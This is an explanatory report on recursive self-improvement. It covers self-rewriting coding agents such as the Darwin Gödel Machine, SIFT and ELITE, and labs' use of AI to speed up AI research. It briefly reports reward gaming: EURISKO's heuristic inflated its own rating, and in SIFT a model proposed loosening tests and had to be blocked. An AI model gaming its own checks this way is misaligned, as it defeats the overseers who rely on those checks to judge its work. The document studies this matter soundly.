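This method may have succeeded where hill climbing stalled for ShinkaEvolve because it made more attempts. A search that tries hundreds of edits per round can fail many times before it needs a different parent, whereas ShinkaEvolve's runs were only about 150 programs long.

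Beck and colleagues also tried evolution strategies, which worked well on Countdown, on models with 20 to 30 billion weights. Changing the weights often raised the programs' average score but lowered their best score, and only the best program matters in this kind of search.

Much of the later work in a long run may also be unnecessary. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined records of such searches and found that, on mathematical problems, a program from the middle of a run often equalled or beat the run's final result once its numerical settings were tuned with a standard method. The searches also tended to redo work they had already discarded.

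Developers are still trying to reduce this waste. *TurboEvolve* (2026) has the model write several different programs in one reply, so that one bad program doesn't waste the whole call. Some designs seem better than others. With matched budgets, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports better results than ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system on six of nine problems. But it compared only evolutionary systems there, so the result can't show whether any of them is worth the extra complexity.

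These results weaken the objection that evolutionary search is too wasteful, but the efficiency comes mostly from the language model. Its proposals are already good, so a search can work with very little selection.

### The evaluator is still a human job

Each of these systems needs an automatic evaluator. Novikov's team excluded tasks that require manual experiments, and mathematicians advised them on how to pose many of the mathematical problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Someone has to do this work before starting the search, which may take only days.

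A noisy evaluator can also make a search choose the wrong program. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design scaffolds for competition mathematics and reported that the best one beat majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and its most common answer is used. Gideoni's team tested scaffolds from several automated searches on a newer competition, and all of them did worse than majority voting. The scaffolds also scored lower on the original questions when tested ten times instead of three, because the searches had picked scaffolds that were partly lucky. When Gideoni's team retested the most promising scaffolds from random sampling before choosing one, the chosen scaffold did about as well as a majority vote of ten answers.

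### The limits of a fixed model

A model can propose something that nobody has written before, as the 48-multiplication method shows, but it is much more likely to propose changes that resemble its training data or the program it is given. ShinkaEvolve improved existing solutions to ten programming contests by only about 2.3 per cent on average, and its changes stayed close to the original programs.

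*SIA* (2026) tested how much a fixed model can limit a search. The task was to write a fast kernel for part of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes. Improving only the scaffold made the kernel 1.14 times as fast as the baseline. Training the model's weights as well made it 14 times as fast, apparently because the model learned techniques specific to the chip. This is a single task, and the gap may be much smaller where the model has already seen many good examples. A fixed model also limits agents that edit their own scaffold, such as those in Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026).

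### Counting the cost of training

The low number of trials leaves out the compute used to train the model that proposes the mutations. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a 1 per cent saving on a run of that size is 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A search with 5,000 trials, each using 100 hours on a processor that performs 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. If the search found that 1 per cent saving, a single training run would save more than five times the compute the search used.

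But if training the model that proposed the changes took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would take a hundred such runs to save as much compute as the training used. Counting all of that compute toward one search would be unfair, since the model is also used to answer millions of unrelated questions, but leaving it out greatly understates how much compute the search depends on. A seed AI that retrained its base model in every round of self-improvement would need the training compute each time.

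## What have programs that rewrite themselves achieved, and at what cost?

A seed AI has to change itself, whereas AlphaEvolve improves other programs while its own code stays the same during a search. Since 2025, several research groups have built coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. These agents have made large gains on programming tests, recently for less than $50 a run. There is much less evidence that they become better at improving themselves.

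### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed EURISKO at Stanford University around 1980. The program used heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an idea is useful, try an extreme version of it". Lenat's previous program, AM, had used a fixed set of heuristics to look for interesting ideas in mathematics, and it stopped finding them once it moved beyond the ideas those heuristics suited. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so one heuristic could change, combine or remove others.

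In 1981, EURISKO designed a fleet that won an American tournament of the war game Traveller, and EURISKO won again the next year under different rules. Lenat regularly went through its ideas and threw out the bad ones, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the victory.

EURISKO could rate its own heuristics wrongly. One heuristic got a high rating by adding its name to the list of creators of valuable heuristics. The program also stopped finding useful changes to its heuristics after a while. Lenat decided that it lacked the ordinary knowledge people use to come up with ideas, and in 1984 he began to write that knowledge down by hand in Cyc.

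### Proving that a change will help

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite serves its goal. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that mathematical statements can refer to themselves. The machine has a problem solver, which does the useful work, and a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine's own code. As Schmidhuber explains in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, once it has found such a proof.

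Suppose the machine has ten hours left and earns one point an hour. A rewrite would take an hour to install and raise the rate to 1.3 points an hour, so the machine would earn 11.7 points instead of 10. The machine can't make the change until it proves that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber argued that any rewrite meeting this condition is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck with a change that looks good but blocks a better one.

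The guarantee covers only what the machine can prove from its axioms. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to pass up rewrites that would help.

In practice, the proofs are the bigger obstacle. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool designed for one setup may confuse a coding agent in another, so even a tool for running tests, which seems certain to help, might not. A proof that it helps would need axioms describing how a network with billions of weights responds to each new tool and task, and nobody knows how to write them. Giving the agent the tool and counting the tasks it solves is far easier. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a workable Gödel machine as out of reach until language-model agents arrived, and the best-known of those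 agents works without proofs.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its base model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which can only show or replace a whole file at a time. Only the scaffold, the code around the model, changes during a run.

The system makes 80 new agents in a run, each by having an existing agent edit a copy of itself. It picks parents at random from the archive, with a weight of:

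weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of test tasks that the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solved half of its tasks and has no children, another solved half and has four children, and a third solved a fifth and has none. Their weights are 0.5, 0.1 and about 0.05, so their chances of being selected are about 77, 15 and 7 per cent. The system is therefore most likely to select good agents that it has rarely tried to improve, but it can also select poor ones.

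OpenAI's o1 model then receives the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, including the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent makes the requested change to its own code, producing the child. A child could in theory cheat by storing answers from the hidden tests, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

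The system tests each child in stages. The child first tries ten tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents try another 140. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it did worse than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors had done worse than their parents.

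Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages. Claude still did the self-editing, but the agents solved the exercises with OpenAI's cheaper o3-mini.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

The first agent solved 20.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best one solved 50.0 per cent. Among human-designed open-source agents whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, the best was OpenHands, which scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot set, the self-rewriting agents' score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

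The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 exercises used in the search, more than seven points higher than on the full set. As with the scaffolds that Gideoni's team retested, the higher score was probably partly due to luck.

The successful changes were practical. The best SWE-bench agent could view part of a file and replace a single passage, and it tried again if its answer was empty or changed only the tests. It could also make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. Most programmers would think of these features, but the agents found and installed them without anyone choosing them from a list.

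Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system missing. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so the editor never improved. Another had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. A third always edited the highest-scoring agent, as does SICA, another group's self-improving agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with Polyglot scores from the 50-exercise set.

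| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Editor never improves | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit handicapped every later agent, and the search made almost no progress. With an editor that never improved, the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so self-improvement in the strict sense accounts for at most the other 11.

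The later agents also seem to have been better at modifying themselves without breaking something. About 51 per cent of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent wrote every change. However, luck may explain some of the 11-point difference on SWE-bench, because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent.

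### Where the $22,000 went

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost $350. If about 41 of the 80 new agents went through all 60 tasks and the rest stopped after ten, the tests alone cost more than $16,000. Testing therefore accounted for at least three quarters of the total, and writing the changes was relatively cheap.

The version without an archive and the version without an improving editor each cost about $10,000. They were probably cheaper than the full version because more of their agents broke early and skipped the longer tests. The comparison is therefore equal in number of agents but not in spending, and the weaker versions might have come closer to the full version's results with another $10,000.

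In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. A score of 50 per cent is therefore a poor measure of programming skill. The rise from 20 to 50 per cent is more reliable, because both agents used the same base model and were equally likely to have memorised an answer. But a better scaffold may also help a model use what it has memorised, so the audit still weakens the result somewhat. The Polyglot result helps here because its exercises are less likely to appear in training data.

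### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that solves more tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. An agent's test score can be a poor guide to how well its modified versions will perform, just as a very good programmer may make poor changes to their own working habits.

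*Huxley-Gödel Machine* proposes to judge an agent by its clade, a biological term for an individual together with all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 5 of its 10 tasks and its descendants solved 10 of 40, while agent B solved 3 of 10 and its descendants solved 27 of 40. A has the higher score of its own, but its clade succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts and B's succeeded in 30 of 50, so the search should put more effort into B.

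A clade with few results could look good or bad by chance, so the search draws a plausible success rate for each clade at random, from a range that narrows as results come in. It then expands the agent whose clade drew the highest rate, which sometimes means choosing a promising agent that has had little testing. The search also adds test tasks one at a time where they seem most useful, instead of giving every agent the same batch. This saves money, but it can favour agents that happened to receive easy tasks.

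According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang's team, which included Schmidhuber, proved that a program with access to the true value of every clade could imitate his Gödel machine, given some reasonable assumptions. A real search has to estimate that value from a limited number of test results, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimates are good enough.

### Comparing failures

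The Darwin and Huxley machines base each edit to an agent on one failed task, and a single failure could have many causes. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, compares records the search has already collected, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

It can compare one agent's attempts at two tasks to find a shared weakness, or compare two agents' attempts at the same task. If only one of the two agents succeeded, the other tries to adapt whatever worked to its own code. The search gives agents tasks that others have failed, to make more of these comparisons possible.

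Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this should help. Suppose an agent fails a task that needs five parts of a scaffold to work. If only one part is broken, a random guess finds it one time in five. A second failed task might depend on only two of the same parts. If both failures have the same cause, the broken part must be one of those two, and a random guess finds it half the time. But if the failures have different causes, the comparison may rule out the broken part. The model assumes that the comparisons are sound, so evidence for the method has to come from benchmarks.

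On Polyglot, the system raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The resulting scaffold scored 96.9 per cent when Liu's team combined it with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores are far higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but much of the difference is due to newer base models, since the starting agent already solved half of the exercises.

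### A language model as judge

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (SIFT; Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, September 2026) is designed to reduce the cost of testing. A language model reads the code of two agents and picks the one that looks better, without seeing the test tasks or the results. Each new agent goes through up to ten such comparisons with the strongest agents so far.

The comparisons may contradict one another, so SIFT fits a strength θ to every agent using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking:

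chance that agent i beats agent j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

An agent of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. SIFT picks parents using this ranking and any test scores it has, with a penalty for agents it has already picked often. It can build on a child before that child's test results arrive, and it tests the most promising agents first.

Ten comparisons with GPT-5.4 as the judge cost about 44 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot exercises with o3-mini costs about $6. SIFT raised o3-mini's score on the full Polyglot set from 14.2 to 35.1 per cent, and three repeats scored between 32.0 and 35.6. Without the judge, SIFT reached 29.8 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7. Fu and colleagues give two figures for the cost of the main run, about $87 and $150, both far below $22,000.

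The judge is most useful when test scores are misleading. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the starting agent solved 26.0 tasks on average. The agent that scored highest in the search solved only 25.0 when Fu and colleagues tested it properly. The agent the judge chose had scored slightly lower in the search but solved 32.7. The judge had detected that the highest-scoring agent's main new feature, a check on its own answers, was switched off by default.

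SIFT's best results depend on a judge much more capable than the model doing the programming. That is a sensible way to save money, but it means an outside intelligence supplies part of the improvement. The testing code also needs protection, because the model that suggests changes sometimes proposed looser tests, for example with longer time limits, and Fu's team had to block such changes.

### Improvement without test scores

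*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, dated November 2026), which Schmidhuber again co-wrote, describes ELITE, a system that uses no test scores in its search. In each round, a model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It writes each one separately, starting from the same parent, and compares the seven versions to see which ideas work together. It then rewrites the compatible ideas as a single child.

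In one case, a version of the command tool reported whether a command had failed, and another version could read very long outputs. ELITE combined the two, and the new tool returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct error code. A search that keeps only one version would have lost one of these features.

Simple automatic checks make sure that the child runs and uses its tools correctly. Without them, the average result was no better than the starting agent, because broken code entered the lineage and stayed there.

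Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more demanding set of software problems. All three started from the same agent and used the same base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives each system's average percentage over three runs, and the cost and duration of a run.

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost | Hours |
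|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | $45 | 43 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | $30 | 16 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | $8 | 5 |

The Darwin and Huxley machines gained more than 26 points on the tasks used in their search, but almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. Much of the improvement seems to have been specific to those tasks. ELITE had no access to the scores, yet did nearly as well on SWE-bench Pro and kept some of its advantage elsewhere. This is a strong argument against relying on a single set of tests, though the experiment used fairly small samples of each benchmark.

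Zhang and colleagues had found better transfer in 2025. Their best agent on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. Perhaps a very crude agent gains from almost any sensible improvement, while a better one has fewer general weaknesses left to fix.

### Why the price fell

The next table lists the starting and final scores of the five systems. The systems used different base models and were tested on different benchmarks, so the gains do not show which system is best.

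| System | How it decides what to build on | Benchmark and base model | Start (%) | End (%) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's own test score and number of children | SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 | $22,000 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Test scores of an agent and its descendants | SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0 | 88.3 | $30 |
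| Mendel Gödel Machine | As above, with edits based on comparisons | Polyglot, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.8 | 93.3 | |
| SIFT | A model's judgement of the code, plus some tests | Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2 | 35.1 | $87 to $150 |
| ELITE | A model combines compatible changes | SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0 | 85.6 | $8 |

Most of the fall in price from $22,000 to $8 must have come from cheaper models rather than better search methods. When Ren's team reran the original Darwin Gödel Machine with a cheap new model, it cost $45, almost 500 times less than in 2025. The comparison is inexact, because the agents in the rerun attempted 810 tasks, probably less than a third as many as in the original run, and the tasks were different. ELITE's method reduced the price by a further factor of about six.

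The prices also leave out the computation used to train the base models, as well as the researchers' time.

### Do later rounds make a better improver?

A seed AI's later improvements should depend on its earlier ones, and one run of ELITE gives some idea of whether this happens. In that run, which Ren's team examined closely, the first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent. The other four accepted updates together added only five points, or three tasks out of 60, and the score fell twice along the way.

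Six of the first seven trial versions, each with one improvement, had already scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent, so almost any single sensible change was enough for most of the final gain. The agent seems to have been recovering from a basic weakness in its original scaffold, rather than building each improvement on the last.

The score has a ceiling, so the slowdown looks a little worse than it was. The first update removed more than half of the agent's failures, and the later ones removed about a quarter of the remainder. When Ren and colleagues started with mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, and used Claude Opus 5.5, most of the gain came from later updates. The first update only raised the score from 71.7 to 73.3 per cent, but the score reached 83.3 after the sixth. Later rounds can therefore still help, but this was one run on 60 tasks. It doesn't show whether the later agents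 were better at finding improvements or just had more rounds to find them.

Changing the base model can raise scores more than the whole search does. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised o3-mini's score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0 per cent with the original scaffold and only 33.3 with the evolved one. The scaffold mattered much more on SWE-bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0 per cent with the original scaffold and 59.5 with the evolved one. The original tool for replacing whole files was probably a serious handicap on SWE-bench, where fixes often involve several files in a large project, but not on Polyglot, where most exercises need only one.

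Most of these systems also keep part of the improvement process fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it picks parents or manages its archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) adds that people wrote its procedure for turning failures into instructions for the next edit, so an agent can get better at carrying out instructions without getting better at deciding what to improve. *Hyperagents* combines the agent that solves tasks and the procedure that improves it into one program that can edit both. This is closer to a seed AI, but the program still needs a base model to write the edits.

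*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) derives a formal limit for such systems. If the models, tools and tests stay fixed, an unchanging program with access to all of them could compute everything that the self-editing agents can. So an agent can't escape the limits of its resources just by rewriting its own code. But the unchanging program might take a million times as long, and an intelligence explosion depends on speed, which the result doesn't limit.

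None of the five systems is a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense. They can read and change their own scaffolds, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's improving editor did better than a fixed one, which is some evidence of strong self-improvement. But the base model supplies most of the intelligence, and the systems cannot understand or change its weights. They are closest to Yudkowsky's third stage, because they find many minor improvements but still need people to supply a more capable base model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training code and produce a new base model, but they did not try this because training a model takes so much computation.

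## Is AI speeding up the development of AI at the laboratories?

The agents that rewrite themselves leave their base model unchanged, because training a new one takes so much computation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have enough computing power to train new models, and they use their current models to help build the next ones. Their figures show that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of the work, but are much weaker evidence of how much this speeds up the development of better models.

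### Models that write code and run experiments

The laboratories still train their models by gradient descent, but a finished model helps researchers prepare the next one. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* explains that it can write code, design experiments, test systems, look for algorithms and evaluate results. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind said in September 2026 that the company could already see this kind of feedback loop. Evolutionary search is one of several tools. AlphaEvolve, which uses it, cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent, but researchers mostly hand over ordinary programming and experimental work.

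Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in May that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on systems that speed up their own development, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell how well this is going. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The companies therefore decide what to measure and what to publish.

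### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic published an index of its own automation in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without people. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as work that Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 5 is much more demanding. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

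Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any time.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, of which 378 were the most specific. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Because a Claude model judged how much work Claude was doing, it may have overstated Claude's role. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic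 plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could help to check the levels.

Even a perfectly accurate index would measure who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. Suppose an engineer used to approve each edit an agent made and now checks only the finished program. The task moves from level 3 to level 4, even if she saves only a few minutes. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, more participation by AI does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

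### Eight times the code, less than twice the speed

Anthropic has published three other figures that come closer to measuring speed, and they differ greatly. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey for the April system card of Claude Mythos Preview, staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite both figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and consider the survey estimate very likely too high. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI has made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast.

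The lowest figure is probably the most relevant, because it concerns research as a whole. More code is useful only if it leads to better models, and people may misjudge how much time a tool saves them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier risk report, mentions METR's research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from surveys like Anthropic's.

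The three figures could all still be roughly right. Suppose researchers spend half of a project working and the other half waiting for computers. If AI makes their work four times as fast, the project takes 62.5 per cent as long as before, so research is only 1.6 times as fast.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its target of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the target and measured the results itself. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

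By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. But running time measures input, so three agents that work all day on the same bug count as three workdays even if the researcher throws away two of the answers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

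Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This count is closer to a measure of progress, but OpenAI notes that its computing power grew significantly over the same period, which alone would have allowed more experiments.

The most useful data concern whether agents succeed at real tasks. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and sorted tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition of an intern, which allows for human direction, but the longer tasks still take up some of a researcher's time.

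The success rates are also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. If they trust their agents more and give them harder problems, the success rate may not rise even if the agents improve. The rate could also rise simply because researchers have learned which tasks agents are good at.

OpenAI's figures also show that high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of what its agents write. People still set the research priorities, judge which results are worth pursuing and decide whether to scale a system up.

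### Google DeepMind's claim

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the *Financial Times* at the end of November that recent gains in Gemini's capabilities came from advances in recursive self-improvement (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He also said these advances had sped up model development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He added that Google would keep human oversight of the process because of the risk of losing control.

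He gave no measurement to support the claim. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he disclosed neither the size of the effect nor the full training process. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also attributed many of Gemini's gains to investments and decisions that DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and said that there had been no sudden change.

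More computing power may also explain much of Gemini 4's improvement. In September, Kilpatrick called it Google's largest and most ambitious pre-training run so far, according to Playtech. A larger run would probably produce a better model even if AI had not helped with the research. To separate the two effects, Google would have to estimate how good Gemini 4 would have been with the same computing power but no AI assistance, and it has not published such an estimate.

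### Why automating most tasks may not help much

A laboratory can automate most of its work and still speed up only modestly, because the remaining tasks take as long as before. For example, if AI makes coding ten times as fast and analysis three times as fast in a research project that used to take 100 days, the project's other tasks still take the same number of days.

| Stage of the project | Days without AI | Days with AI |
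|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 4 |
| Analysing results | 15 | 5 |
| Waiting for training runs | 25 | 25 |
| Reviewing code | 10 | 20 |
| Choosing what to try | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 64 |

AI now does work that used to take 55 of the 100 days, but the project is only about 1.6 times as fast. Reviewing takes longer because there is more code to review. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

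Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If we treat Anthropic's 26 per cent as a share of working time, doing that share ten times as fast would make research about 1.3 times as fast overall. Even if Claude did it instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the other work, so the true gain could be larger.

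For recursive self-improvement, the next model matters more than the current one. In the example, coding now takes four of the 64 days, so a model that wrote code instantly would save only those four. Later models can keep speeding up research only if they take over the reviewing and choosing, or find ways to learn as much from shorter training runs. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

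The law is less restrictive when researchers work on several projects at once. Without AI, the project in the table takes 75 days of a researcher's time, excluding the wait for training runs. If agents do the coding and analysis without her help, it takes only the 30 days she spends reviewing and choosing, so she could complete two and a half times as many projects. But she would also need two and a half times as many training runs, and computing power might then become the main limit.

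### Agents as researchers

If choosing and judging become the bottleneck, it matters whether agents can do them too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the kind of data given to a model for tables.

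An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, but not the researchers' answer. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, a separate budget for experiments, and web access. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers on a scale from 1 to 6, as if reviewing them for a conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The engineering went better than expected. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

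The agents had much worse judgment. They started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Both spent less than half of the money available to run the model.

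The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The agents' reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. This suggests that AI may be better at recognising weak research than at avoiding it. If so, a laboratory could train agents to satisfy the reviewer. However, both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

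Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a different scaffold, and saw nearly all of the same failures. Better models have come out since, so the results may already be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more favourable result from Anthropic, which compared the decisions that people and Claude made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because choosing a good next step in a project is probably easier than planning a whole project.

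It is also unclear how much these failures would slow a laboratory down. Agents already beat human experts on some tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of the development of leading models consists of such tasks and how much requires open-ended research.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

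Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop can sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point is a small step, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. The condition is:

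return on research × extra research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return on research plays the same part as r in the growth model. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year, and research effort has also roughly tripled, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. The third term is about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. That leaves the middle term, x:

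1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress will slow as ideas get harder to find. One doubling of efficiency yields 4.5 points, which would nearly double research effort if each point added 15 per cent. Each point must therefore add at least that much.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff had estimated. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds only about 47 per cent to research effort, so the loop would slow down without more people or computers. To reach the threshold, research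 productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the 16 points.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Human work is only part of research effort, so making it four times as productive raises total effort less than fourfold. If the 16 points had only doubled research effort, each point would have added about 4.4 per cent.

But the effect of each point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 25 per cent in total, the last eight must have raised it 3.2-fold to reach the same fourfold gain. That is nearly 16 per cent per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

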